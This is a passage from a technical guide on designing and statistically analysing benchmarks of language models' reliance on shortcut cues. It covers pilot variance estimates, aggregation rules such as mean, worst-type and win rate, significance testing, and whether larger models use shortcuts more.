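Estimates from a pilot are rough. Kishore's simulated data included only three models as raters, and the estimated variance in their strictness was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A pilot with eight models and six types gives more information about the model-by-type variance, because it provides (8 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 35 independent pieces of evidence. At best, an estimate of 0.0025 would have a 95% interval of about 0.0016 to 0.0043. With the costs used earlier, the ideal number of items per type would then be between about 370 and 610, which is precise enough for planning.

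Anand recommends reporting the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can detect, rather than a reliability coefficient, which is harder to estimate. This difference is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), or 6.0 points for the six-type design without wording error. In Anand's data, the uncertainty was about 7% for this measure but over 100% for the variance between systems, which a coefficient also requires.

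A builder should re-estimate the variances when newer models replace the ones in the pilot. A shortcut type that separated the older models well becomes uninformative if the newer models all score close to 100%. The pilot also can't show whether the suite omits an important cue. Messing makes this point about a toxic-language test that could give precise results but still miss part of the problem because it leaves out coded hate speech.

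### A broad screen followed by deep sets

A builder can get much of the benefit of both breadth and depth by testing in two stages. The first is a *screen* that covers many types with a few items each. The second concentrates on types where the screen found problems. For a budget of 3,000 items, one possible design is:

| Stage | Types | Items per type | Purpose | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
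| Screen | 12 | 100 | overall comparison and finding weaknesses | 1.8 points overall |
| Deep sets | 3 | 600 | close study of selected types | 1.6 points per type |

With the assumed variances and ignoring wording, this design is slightly more precise than six types with 500 items each, both overall (1.8 points against 2.2) and for the types studied in depth (1.6 against 1.7). But it requires developing twelve types instead of six, which adds $12,000 in the example. A team that can only afford six could more realistically screen those six and then build deep sets for two of them.

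The items in the screen should vary as much as possible. Ten constructions with ten items each are better than one with 100, since the aim is to find out whether the shortcut type causes problems at all. Half the items should be aligned and half conflicting. If a model scores 90% on 50 aligned items and 70% on 50 conflicting ones, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. The screen can therefore find large weaknesses but will miss many small ones.

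The deep sets should then include new constructions, control clauses, several cue strengths and a second task, so that the builder can see when the shortcut misleads a model and whether the weakness extends beyond one sentence pattern.

*Efficient Benchmarking* tested a similar idea, Flash-HELM, for ranking new models. Flash-HELM starts with 20 examples per scenario, and only models that might rank highly move on to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all examples. For seven new models, the ranks were close to those from the full benchmark, at between a 20th and a 200th of the cost. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) also reports that choosing items adaptively usually ranked models better than random sampling at the same cost, especially with small budgets. Both methods are meant to rank models, whereas a shortcut screen is meant to find the shortcut types that cause failures, so they support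 the general approach more than this design.

The types with the largest gaps in the screen will tend to have smaller gaps when tested again, because those gaps were partly due to chance. The builder should therefore use new items for the deep sets and estimate the gaps from those items alone. The overall comparison should use only the screen, since an average that includes the deep sets would give extra weight to types that models fail.

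The builder should also fix the selection rule before seeing the results, for example by choosing the types with the largest average gap across all models. Every model should then take the same deep sets. Choosing types because one model fails them would bias any comparison against that model.

One of the three deep sets is worth using on a type chosen at random from those that all the models passed. If that set reveals a clear gap, the screen is probably missing weaknesses in other types too, and the next version should have more constructions or items per type.

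## Combining scores into a ranking

In the zero-shot results of Shortcut Suite, negation clauses lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 31.3 points but left that of Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, almost unchanged. Llama is therefore far more robust to negation words than GPT-4 if robustness is measured by the size of the drop, but the two are level if it is measured by accuracy on the altered items. Llama and Mistral-7B are just as hard to rank, because Llama does better on the base set and on negation, position and style but averages 16.3% on the conflicting overlap items, where Mistral averages 82.0%.

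| Model | Standard | Overlap, aligned | Overlap, conflicting | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.5 | 82.0 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 98.2 | 16.3 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 53.8 |

"More robust" could mean that a model gets more answers right when a cue is present, that it loses less accuracy because of the cue, or that no cue makes it fail badly. Any formula that combines scores into a ranking has to favour one of these meanings.

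### Five rules and what they value

The rules below combine a model's results on *t* shortcut types. Its score on a type is *s*, its shortcut gap is *g*, and its rank among the *m* models is *r*. For the three overlap types, *s* is accuracy on conflicting items, and *g* is the gap between accuracy on aligned items and accuracy on conflicting items. For the other types, *s* is accuracy on altered items, and *g* is the gap between accuracy on the base set and accuracy on altered items.

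| Rule | Formula | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Σ*s* / *t* | 74.2 | 61.3 | 35.5 |
| Mean gap (lower is better) | Σ*g* / *t* | 16.8 | −9.8 | 40.8 |
| Worst type | lowest *s* | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0.8 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | Σ*r* / *t* | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Win rate | wins / (*t* × (*m* − 1)) | 83% | 33% | 33% |

**Mean score** gives every type equal weight, which is a judgement, and lets strength on one cue make up for weakness on another. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plain average implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable. Overlap has half the weight here, and Mistral beats Llama on this measure only if that weight is more than about 18%.

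**Mean gap** counts only the change in accuracy, so it favours models that guess. Negative gaps also cancel out positive ones. Mistral ranks first by this rule because it did much better on conflicting overlap items than on aligned ones, which probably reflects its tendency to answer "neutral". With absolute gaps, GPT-4 leads with an average of 17.9 points, against 18.7 for Mistral and 41.3 for Llama. The mean gap can help explain a model's results, but it is a poor basis for a ranking.

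**Worst type** ranks models by their lowest score, so high scores on other types can't make up for it. It suits a user who can't predict which cues will come up and for whom one serious weakness would be harmful. It can produce a very different order from the mean. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that evaluation scores go out of date, applied both rules to 22 models on five tests from HELM. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 5th by mean and 12th by weakest test because it scored only 0.28 on a mathematics test. On a second HELM leaderboard, none of the top five models by mean were in the top five by weakest test.

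**Average rank** and **win rate** use only the order of the models on each type. They always agree when no scores are tied, because a model ranked *r* out of *m* on a type beats *m* − *r* others. Neither requires scores on different types to be comparable, which is useful when some types have two labels and others have three. But both ignore the size of a lead. On subsequence items, Mistral's 68-point lead over Llama and its 0.4-point lead over GPT-4 each count as one win. GPT-4's only other loss was to Llama on negation, by 0.3 points. Both of GPT-4's losses are well within sampling error, so a builder who uses ranks should count such cases as ties.

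Luck especially affects the top of a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark whose top score rose 13 times in 2025. Seven of those increases were smaller than the amount by which luck had probably inflated the current leaders' scores.

Win rate is also hard to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place, assuming that training on a task would make the model the best at it. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model would need training on 22 tasks under win rate and 13 under the mean. With 57 subjects and 22 models, the figures were 44.5 and 16. A plausible reason is that a very high score on one task can offset several weak ones in a mean, while a win counts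 the same however large it is. Resistance to manipulation matters for suites with published items, though keeping some items private deals with manipulation more directly.

### Deciding which scores to combine

The scores chosen as input can affect a ranking as much as the rule for combining them. The mean scores above use only conflicting items for overlap, which raises the score of a model that tends to answer "neutral" and lowers the score of one that tends to answer "entailment". Using balanced accuracy reduces this problem, and a builder can also rescale the scores (shown here out of 100) to account for chance.

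| Average over the six types | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap scored on conflicting items only | 61.3 | 35.5 |
| Overlap scored by balanced accuracy | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| The same, rescaled | 23.2 | 23.2 |

Mistral leads Llama by 26 points in the first version, Llama leads slightly in the second, and the two tie in the third. All three versions are plain averages of the same published results, and GPT-4 comes first in each. The rescaled version seems best for a suite meant to test reliance on cues, because it doesn't reward a fixed preference for one label and it puts two-label and three-label types on the same scale. But no ranking of Mistral and Llama would be convincing on this evidence.

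### How adding a model can reorder the others

Mistral and Llama 2 13B also tie on win rate, with four wins each out of a possible 12. Adding another model to the comparison can put either one ahead, even though their own answers stay the same. Adding Llama 2 70B puts Llama 2 13B ahead, with eight wins out of 18 to Mistral's seven, while adding Gemini-Pro instead puts Mistral ahead by six wins to five.

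Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain this using *social choice theory*, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. They treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. In a shortcut suite, the voters would be the shortcut types. Their example starts with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, and later adds a fourth model, D.

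| Number of tasks | Order of A, B and C | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B have ten wins each and C has seven. Zhang and Hardt's formula divides wins by the number of tasks times the number of models, so the win rates are 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27. After D is added, B beats it on all nine tasks but A beats it on only six. This breaks the tie, with 19 wins for B and 16 for A, even though A, B and C keep the same order on every task. The paper gives A's new win rate as 17/36, but a recount gives 16/36. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

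A different rule for ranks would not fully solve the problem. *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, applies to any method that turns several rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. For benchmarks, it shows that no method based only on the models' order on each task can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the overall order regardless of the others.
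- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, so adding a third model can't affect it.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Win rate fails the third condition. An alternative is *pairwise majority*, which ranks one model above another if it does better on most tasks. Under this rule, adding D can't change the order of A and B, but the rule may not produce a ranking. In the nine-task example, A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so the results form a cycle.

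The theorem doesn't cover mean scores, because they use more than the order of the models on each task. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' means. But averaging requires scores on different tasks to be comparable. Zhang and Hardt note that if progress is easier on one task than on another, a mean rewards work on the easier one.

#### When majority comparisons do give a ranking

Arrow's fourth condition is the easiest to give up, since real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking in practice. It treated HELM's metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as the voters, and compared three to five models at a time on 57 exam subjects. The majority comparisons formed a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, versus 67% for random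 rankings. The rate was 100% with three accuracy metrics, but 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

Circles are still easy to find if one looks for them. When the researchers searched for sets of three models that formed one, they succeeded in 51 of the 57 subjects. They therefore recommend a sequence of checks:

1. See whether the majority comparisons produce a complete ranking, and report it if they do.
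2. If not, see whether one model beats every other.
3. If no model does, report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

Applying this to the eight models in Shortcut Suite, using the scores from the table of rules, gives a clear winner but no complete ranking. GPT-4 beats every other model on at least five of the six shortcut types, and Gemini-Pro beats each of the remaining models on at least four. Llama 2 7B and ChatGLM3-6B come seventh and eighth. Among the four models in between (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B), five of the six pairs tie because one model is better on the three overlap types and the other on negation, position and style.

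Counting overlap as one type would break most of these ties. Llama 2 13B would beat Mistral on three of the four types, but Mistral would still have the higher mean, by 50.9 to 45.0, because its lead on overlap is much larger than its deficits on the other three.

### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt also measured how much the tasks in real benchmarks disagree, and how easily the overall rankings change. They define *diversity* as 1 minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

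diversity = 1 − 12*D* / (*t*² × (*m*³ − *m*))

A model's total is the sum of its ranks over all the tasks, and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically, and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

For the three models compared above, the rank totals over the six types are 8, 14 and 14, with an average of 12. *D* is therefore 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, and diversity is 1 − (12 × 24) / (36 × 24) = 0.67. With all eight models, diversity falls to 0.37. It depends on the models as well as the types, and models with very similar abilities tend to raise it because much of their order is then due to chance.

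*Sensitivity* is the largest share of model pairs that swap places after a change that Zhang and Hardt consider irrelevant. A second version records the furthest that any one model moves, as a share of the length of the ranking. The changes depend on the type of benchmark:

- For benchmarks that average scores, the researchers replace some of the correct labels in each task with random ones. This pulls every model towards the same score on that task, so the models keep their order but the task has less influence on the average.
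- For benchmarks that use win rates, they rank the top 20% of models on their own, then add whichever of the other models disturb that ranking most.

Across seven score-based and eleven rank-based benchmarks, the more diverse ones were generally more sensitive to the changes tested. For score-based benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that swapped order and 0.77 with the furthest that any model moved. For rank-based benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. GLUE, a set of nine fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the changes could swap 11% of its model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common-sense questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and the changes could swap 54% of its pairs. In more than half of the rank-based benchmarks, adding weaker models could move a top model by at least half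 the length of the ranking.

#### How far the trade-off reaches

Much of the pattern for score-based benchmarks follows from the definitions. Adding random labels has the same effect on the ranking as reducing a task's weight. No set of weights can change the overall order if all tasks rank the models identically, but some weights probably will if the tasks disagree. The two artificial benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt included as extremes, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, may also have raised the correlation.

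The search can also give one task at least 100 times the weight of another, which few people would call an irrelevant change to a benchmark. When the researchers limited the ratio to two to one, the share of pairs that could swap on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%. That is still a lot, since two sensible people might easily differ that much about weights, but it suggests that moderate disagreement affects the ranking much less than the headline figures imply.

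The trade-off doesn't contradict the case for testing many shortcut types either. Once the weights are fixed, adding types makes a model's average more precise, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be. The choice of weights matters more when the models rank differently on different types. Zhang and Hardt's results are a good reason to distrust a single ranking from a diverse suite, but they don't make the separate results less useful. For example, GPT-4's 54.3% on the negation set doesn't change when a builder adds other types or models.

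### Why a profile isn't always enough

A *profile* lists a model's results for each shortcut type without combining them, as in the table of three models at the start of this section. It avoids the problem of aggregation, shows patterns such as Llama 2 13B's tendency to answer "entailment", and lets readers focus on the cues that occur in their own data.

But people usually need to choose one model. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, give two objections to leaving the choice to each user. First, developers can't feasibly release a separate model for every purpose, so they need some measure of general ability. Second, choosing by category doesn't remove the disagreement between rankings, because benchmarks for similar skills also rank models differently. Among nine language-understanding tests, the average agreement between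 rankings was 0.54, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

One study found that benchmarks rank models differently partly because each model's training happened to prepare it better for some tests than for others. Fine-tuning 61 models on the training data for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them raised the average agreement between benchmark rankings from 0.52 to 0.76. The tests themselves may therefore cause less of the conflict than the raw results suggest. Fine-tuning before testing doesn't suit most shortcut suites, though, because it could teach a model to use or avoid a cue, and readers want to know what the released model does.

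The second objection applies to shortcut suites too, since models can rank differently on the three overlap types, even though the types look alike. Still, a profile is enough to order 12 of the 28 pairs of models in Shortcut Suite, because one model in each of those pairs scores higher on all six types (using conflicting items for overlap). For example, GPT-4 beats Gemini-Pro on every type, so it has the higher mean whatever the weights. Weights only matter for the other 16 pairs, though some of the leads in the 12 are under one point and may be due to chance.

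When users have different needs, a shortlist may serve them better than a ranking. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards based on users' votes. In its example, 40% of users dislike all the top-ranked models, and moving one model they prefer into the top tier would solve the problem. The builder of a shortcut suite could similarly list the best model for each main use, such as judging arguments or sorting customer reviews.

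### Setting weights and checking them

If readers do need a single number, a weighted mean of rescaled scores is the easiest to interpret:

overall score = Σ(*w* × *s*), with weights *w* that add up to 1

The builder should publish the combined score after the profile. The weights should be chosen before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is too easy to find weights that favour a particular model. Someone who wanted Llama 2 13B to beat Mistral on the conflicting and altered items could give overlap 15% of the weight and defend this as a way to limit the influence of three similar sets.

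The right weights depend on what the score is for. A company choosing a model could base them on how often each cue occurs in its data and how serious the resulting mistakes would be. For general research, equal weights are a reasonable default, with the three overlap sets sharing a single weight. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the weight of each test question until the benchmark ranks models in line with a given set of preferences between them. This could help a company that has already compared some models on its own work, but choosing which preferences to use is still a value judgement.

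The builder should also state what a higher score means. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, argues that a higher rank justifies calling a system better only if the comparison has a stated target and a rule for handling uncertainty. On public benchmarks for AI agents, it was often unclear which of two closely ranked systems was better, and changing how the score balanced success against other considerations could change which system came first.

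Once the results are in, four checks show whether the ranking depends on the weights:

1. Leave out each type in turn.
2. Merge related types, or count them separately.
3. Replace the mean with the median and with the worst type.
4. Treat any two models whose order changes as unranked, and say which check changed it.

*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools for financial tasks, ran such checks. Its overall score is the mean of nine metrics, six of which rely on a model as judge. The researchers left out each metric in turn, gave the judged and automatic metrics equal weight as groups, and tried the median instead of the mean. The lowest rank correlation with the published order of 13 models was 0.974, which corresponds to one swapped pair out of 78, so the ranking depends little on the exact weights.

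More often, only part of a ranking stays the same when the scoring rule changes. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how models adjust their tone to a prompt, recalculated its ranking under several scoring rules. The same models made up the top four and the bottom two each time, but the order within the top three depended on the weights. The paper reports this and treats only the stable parts as findings.

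In Shortcut Suite, GPT-4 stays ahead of Mistral and Llama 2 13B on mean balanced accuracy whichever of the six shortcut types is left out. The order of the other two depends on which types are included. Llama leads Mistral by 55.9 to 54.2 with all six, but Mistral leads if either negation or position is left out, and the two tie at 56.4 without style. A fair ranking would put GPT-4 first and leave the other two unranked, with their scores on each type alongside so that a reader who cares mainly about overlap or negation can still choose between them.

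## Comparing models fairly

With a prompt that asked for reasoning but gave no examples, Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly answered 63.5% of the conflicting subsequence items in Shortcut Suite, and GPT-4 answered 61.3%. GPT-4's score is probably based on only 150 items, which gives the 2.2-point difference a margin of error of about eight points, so we can't tell from these figures which model relies less on the cue.

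A comparison that could show this has seven steps:

1. State the claim, including the models, shortcut types and conditions it covers.
2. Fix the types, metrics and weights before running anything.
3. Match the conditions that should be equal, such as prompts or costs.
4. Run every model on the same items.
5. Test the differences item by item.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.
7. Publish the result for every item.

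"Model A is more robust than model B" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies what to measure and which result would refute it, such as "Without examples and at default reasoning effort, A loses less accuracy than B when a negation clause is added to MultiNLI hypotheses." *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes a strict way of fixing such choices. Before they start testing the model, evaluators write and approve the experiments and a draft report with empty results tables. Having the tables already laid out makes it hard to switch metrics later.

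### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

According to NAAIMES, every model should always be scored the same way, but whether they should all get the same prompts depends on the goal. A model's results on a prompt that doesn't suit it give little idea of what it could do with a better one.

That advice is about tests of capability and leaves out tests of *propensity*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Reliance on shortcuts is closer to a propensity. A model may be able to work out who recommended whom but still match words when nothing in the prompt tells it to be careful. Using the same set of ordinary prompt wordings for every model is therefore the better default for a shortcut suite.

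Tuned prompts suit a company that will write its own prompt for whichever model it picks. The comparison is fair only if each model gets the same amount of tuning, on items that are not in the final test. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but adds that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage. With 3,000 items, a few hundred for tuning should be enough, and they should come from different templates.

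Testing a model on the same items used to tune its prompt inflates the final score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and for any two of them, one gives a right answer and the other a wrong one on 20% of items. On a set of 150 items, the highest score among the ten will be, on average, about four percentage points above their true accuracy through luck alone.

Tuning a prompt on a shortcut suite's conflicting items can produce one that warns against the cue. A warning such as "Shared words don't prove entailment" may help a model on these items without improving how it handles cues the prompt doesn't mention. Tuning on the base set avoids this. If the company plans to use such a warning, it can tune on both aligned and conflicting items and report that it did.

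### Equal tokens or equal cost

Equal token limits give answers the same maximum length. They don't equalise computation, because large models use more of it per token and models divide text into tokens differently. An equal limit supports a claim about what models do within a given length, provided that it cuts off few responses.

Comparing models at equal cost is more useful to a buyer. If model A charges $10 per million output tokens and model B charges $1, the price of a 500-token answer from A buys 5,000 tokens from B, or ten answers of the same length. But prices change, so a result at equal cost needs to include the date of the prices used.

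Spending the extra money on repeated answers can make a model's final answers follow a misleading cue more often. Suppose a model gets a two-label item right in only 40% of runs because the cue usually misleads it. A majority vote over nine runs would be right only 27% of the time. Longer reasoning might help on such items, so the builder should report how each model used its budget.

| Condition | Claim it supports |
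|---|---|
| Same wordings for all | Asked in the same ordinary ways, A relies less on the cue than B |
| Best prompt for each | With equal tuning effort, A can reach a higher score than B |
| Same token limit | Within this length, A does better than B |
| Same cost | For this much money on this date, A does better than B |
| Default settings | As its provider delivers it, A does better than B |

If the budget allows, the builder can run each model at two or three levels of reasoning effort and plot accuracy against cost, instead of choosing one level. The builder should also name the company that ran the model. NAAIMES warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because some store its numbers at lower precision.

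### Testing the differences item by item

When two models answer the same items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right can show which is better. Suppose they answer 3,000 items as follows.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 1,800 | 325 |
| **A wrong** | 275 | 600 |

A scores 70.8% and B scores 69.2%. They disagree on 600 items, or 20%, and A wins 325 of these. If the models were equally good, each would win about half. *McNemar's test* checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance:

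*z* = (325 − 275) / √(325 + 275) = 2.04

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, so A's lead of 1.7 points just passes. For small differences, the smallest lead that passes is

1.96 × √(share of items on which the models disagree / number of items)

If two models disagree on 20% of items, the smallest significant lead is 1.6 points with 3,000 items and 7.2 points with 150. An unpaired test of two models that each score around 70% would require leads of 2.3 and 10.4 points, so in this case pairing helps about as much as doubling the number of items. With 150 items, the models would disagree on 30, and the closest split that passes an exact test is 21 to 9, a lead of 8 points.

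These thresholds apply to the measured lead. If A's true lead is 1.6 points, the test will detect it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true lead has to be about 2.3 points with 3,000 items or 10.2 points with 150.

Claims about reliance on a cue usually concern gaps, which are harder to compare than scores. With 1,500 aligned and 1,500 conflicting items and the same 20% disagreement, two models' gaps have to differ by about 3.2 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and with 150 of each, by about 10.1. Where each base item has an altered version, the builder can calculate how much each model's score drops on each item, subtract one model's drop from the other's, and test whether the average difference is zero. Testing each model separately isn't enough, because a significant gap for model A and a non-significant one for model B doesn't show that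 the two gaps differ.

#### How many items the closed models answered

Yuan and colleagues mention no sample smaller than 3,000 items per test set, but GPT-4's scores with reasoning suggested a sample of only 150 items per label. The same seems true of GPT-3.5-Turbo and of prompts with examples. Outside the plain zero-shot setting, all 36 of the two models' overlap scores are multiples of 1/150 after rounding, compared with about five expected by chance. On the other four test sets, 19 of their 24 scores in the same settings are multiples of 1/300, compared with about seven expected by chance, so many of those scores may be based on 300 items.

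The code might resolve this, but the repository was empty when Istvan Siket (2024) wrote an open review of the paper in December. Siket also asked whether the models sampled their answers at random and with what settings, which the paper doesn't report.

If the open models answered all 1,500 conflicting items in a set, their scores and GPT-4's don't cover the same items. A fair comparison would use only the items that both models answered, and readers can't identify those from a table of averages.

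### The fixed items or a wider population

A score can describe how a model does on the items in a test (*benchmark accuracy*) or how it would do on all items like them (*generalised accuracy*). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use these terms in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

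The two usually have almost the same estimate but different margins of error. Let *p* be the chance that a model gets a particular item right in a single run, and let each of *n* items have *k* runs. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the model answering the same item differently in different runs:

error variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* × *k*)

For generalised accuracy, the choice of items adds a second term:

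error variance = variance of *p* between items / *n* + average of *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* × *k*)

Suppose a model always gets 100 of 150 items right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 30 right half the time. Its expected score is 76.7%. The table gives the margins of error in percentage points. The last row is for 750 items with the same mix.

| Design | Fixed items | Wider population |
|---|---|---|
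| 150 items, one run | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| 150 items, five runs | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| 750 items, one run | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Repeating the same items makes the score on those items more precise but does little to support claims about a wider population of items. Most claims about shortcuts concern that wider population, so new items are usually a better use of the same 750 calls. McNemar's test, as used above, also treats the items as a sample from a wider population.

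NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, says that the usual standard error, based on the spread of scores across items, gives margins of error that are too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed items). It is valid for generalised accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of items). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed items but not on the wider population.

Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models, which estimate models' abilities and items' difficulties together. In the simplest form,

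log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = model's ability − item's difficulty

where the difficulties are treated as random draws from a population. They tested the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). It gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower margins. The price is more assumptions about the data, although the method offers some ways to check them.

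The study also shows why repeated runs are useful. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, but the models were less consistent when they repeated a question on the argument task. In a shortcut suite, a model that gets the same conflicting items wrong every time probably has a systematic weakness, while one that fails on different items each time may just be unreliable.

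Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses tests of AI agents to argue that running each task several times should be a basic requirement. It points out that developers can fix a known set of failures more easily than they can deal with failures that change from run to run. To find out which kind a model has, evaluators can run perhaps 150 items of a shortcut suite five times and the rest once, which takes less compute than repeating every item.

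#### When the templates are the sample

The builder also has to decide what the wider population is. If it is every sentence that the ten templates in a HANS set can produce, the calculations above hold. If it is word overlap in general, the templates are a sample too, and items from the same template give partly the same information. The variance then grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (items per template − 1) × ρ

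where ρ is the correlation, within a template, between the item-by-item differences of the two models. With 300 items per template and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 30.9. The smallest reliable lead on 3,000 items rises from 1.6 to 8.9 points, as if the set had only 97 independent items. A mixed model can include this effect as an extra term for each template.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

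The more pairs of models a builder tests, the more likely it is that one of them will pass the significance test by luck. The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. The table shows the smallest lead, in points, that passes if models disagree on 20% of items.

| Comparisons | 3,000 items | 150 items |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 1.6 | 7.2 |
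| One model against seven others (7) | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| Every pair of eight models (28) | 2.6 | 11.4 |
| Every pair in all 40 combinations of setting and column (1,120) | 3.3 | 14.9 |

Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many real differences. It orders the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05/28, the second with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first failure. For example, if the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.0015 and 0.0030, the first two pass and the third fails, because its limit is 0.0019.

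Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power only slightly with 3,000 items but a lot with 150. Researchers should therefore name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. If an exploratory difference looks important, they can test it again on new items.

### Do larger models use shortcuts more?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. The best evidence comes from Llama 2, which they tested with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The first number in each cell is accuracy on conflicting subsequence items, and the second is balanced accuracy on the whole subsequence set.

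| Prompt setting | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 59.5 / 56.4 | 12.4 / 49.9 | 3.1 / 51.5 |
| No examples | 46.4 / 59.6 | 6.0 / 52.9 | 53.8 / 57.7 |
| No examples, with reasoning | 42.1 / 52.4 | 56.8 / 54.7 | 44.7 / 57.2 |
| Examples, with reasoning | 37.7 / 54.0 | 37.2 / 45.9 | 54.0 / 61.0 |

With examples and no reasoning, accuracy on conflicting items falls steeply with model size on all three overlap types. A general preference for "entailment" doesn't fully explain this, because the 70B model answered "entailment" on about 98% of the subsequence items but, judging by its accuracy, on at most 76% of the base set. So the largest model seems to rely heavily on overlap in this setting.

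The smallest model's 59.5% is not good evidence that it resists the cue, because it may just be weak at the task. Random guessing would get 67% of these items right, and the 7B model got only 53.3% of the aligned items right.

The negation results with examples have the same problem. Accuracy fell by more points in larger models (3.2 for the 7B model, 8.8 for the 13B and 12.6 for the 70B), but the 7B model scored only 40.2% on the base set, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose. As shares of that margin, the losses are 47%, 34% and 51%, which do not rise steadily with model size.

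The claim fails for Llama 2 when the prompt contains no examples. The 70B model had the highest accuracy of the three on conflicting subsequence and constituent items, and the 13B model had by far the lowest.

Yuan and colleagues add that the pattern persists in Llama 3. Without examples or reasoning, accuracy on conflicting subsequence items fell from 48.3% for the 8B model to 39.9% for the 70B, and on conflicting constituent items from 40.1% to 11.1%. But accuracy on lexical overlap items rose from 89.2% to 96.8%. Negation lowered the larger model's accuracy by more points (14.8 against 10.6), but both models lost about 36% of their accuracy above chance. The paper has no Llama 3 results with examples in the prompt, the setting where the Llama 2 trend was clearest.

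In the open review, Lituiev calls the claim "not uniformly supported". Lituiev notes that the paper tests only one size of Mistral, doesn't discuss why the pattern may not hold for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reports no correlation between size and accuracy. The objection is right, but a correlation would have added little evidence. Three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the three overlap types are too similar to count as separate confirmations.

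Another possible explanation for the results with examples is that larger models follow the examples more closely, including any imbalance in their labels. That would also be a shortcut, but one that comes from the prompt and has little to do with word overlap.

A convincing claim about size would need:

- at least five sizes from one family, with the same training data and the same later training for chat, since five models fall into a predicted order by chance only once in 120 times;
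- the same pattern in two or more other families;
- several sets of examples with balanced labels, and several wordings;
- gaps measured between aligned and conflicting items, alongside balanced accuracy, with models near chance left out;
- shortcut types other than overlap.

The present evidence supports only the claim that larger Llama 2 models answered "entailment" more often on overlap items when given three MultiNLI examples and not asked to reason.

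### Where current models stand

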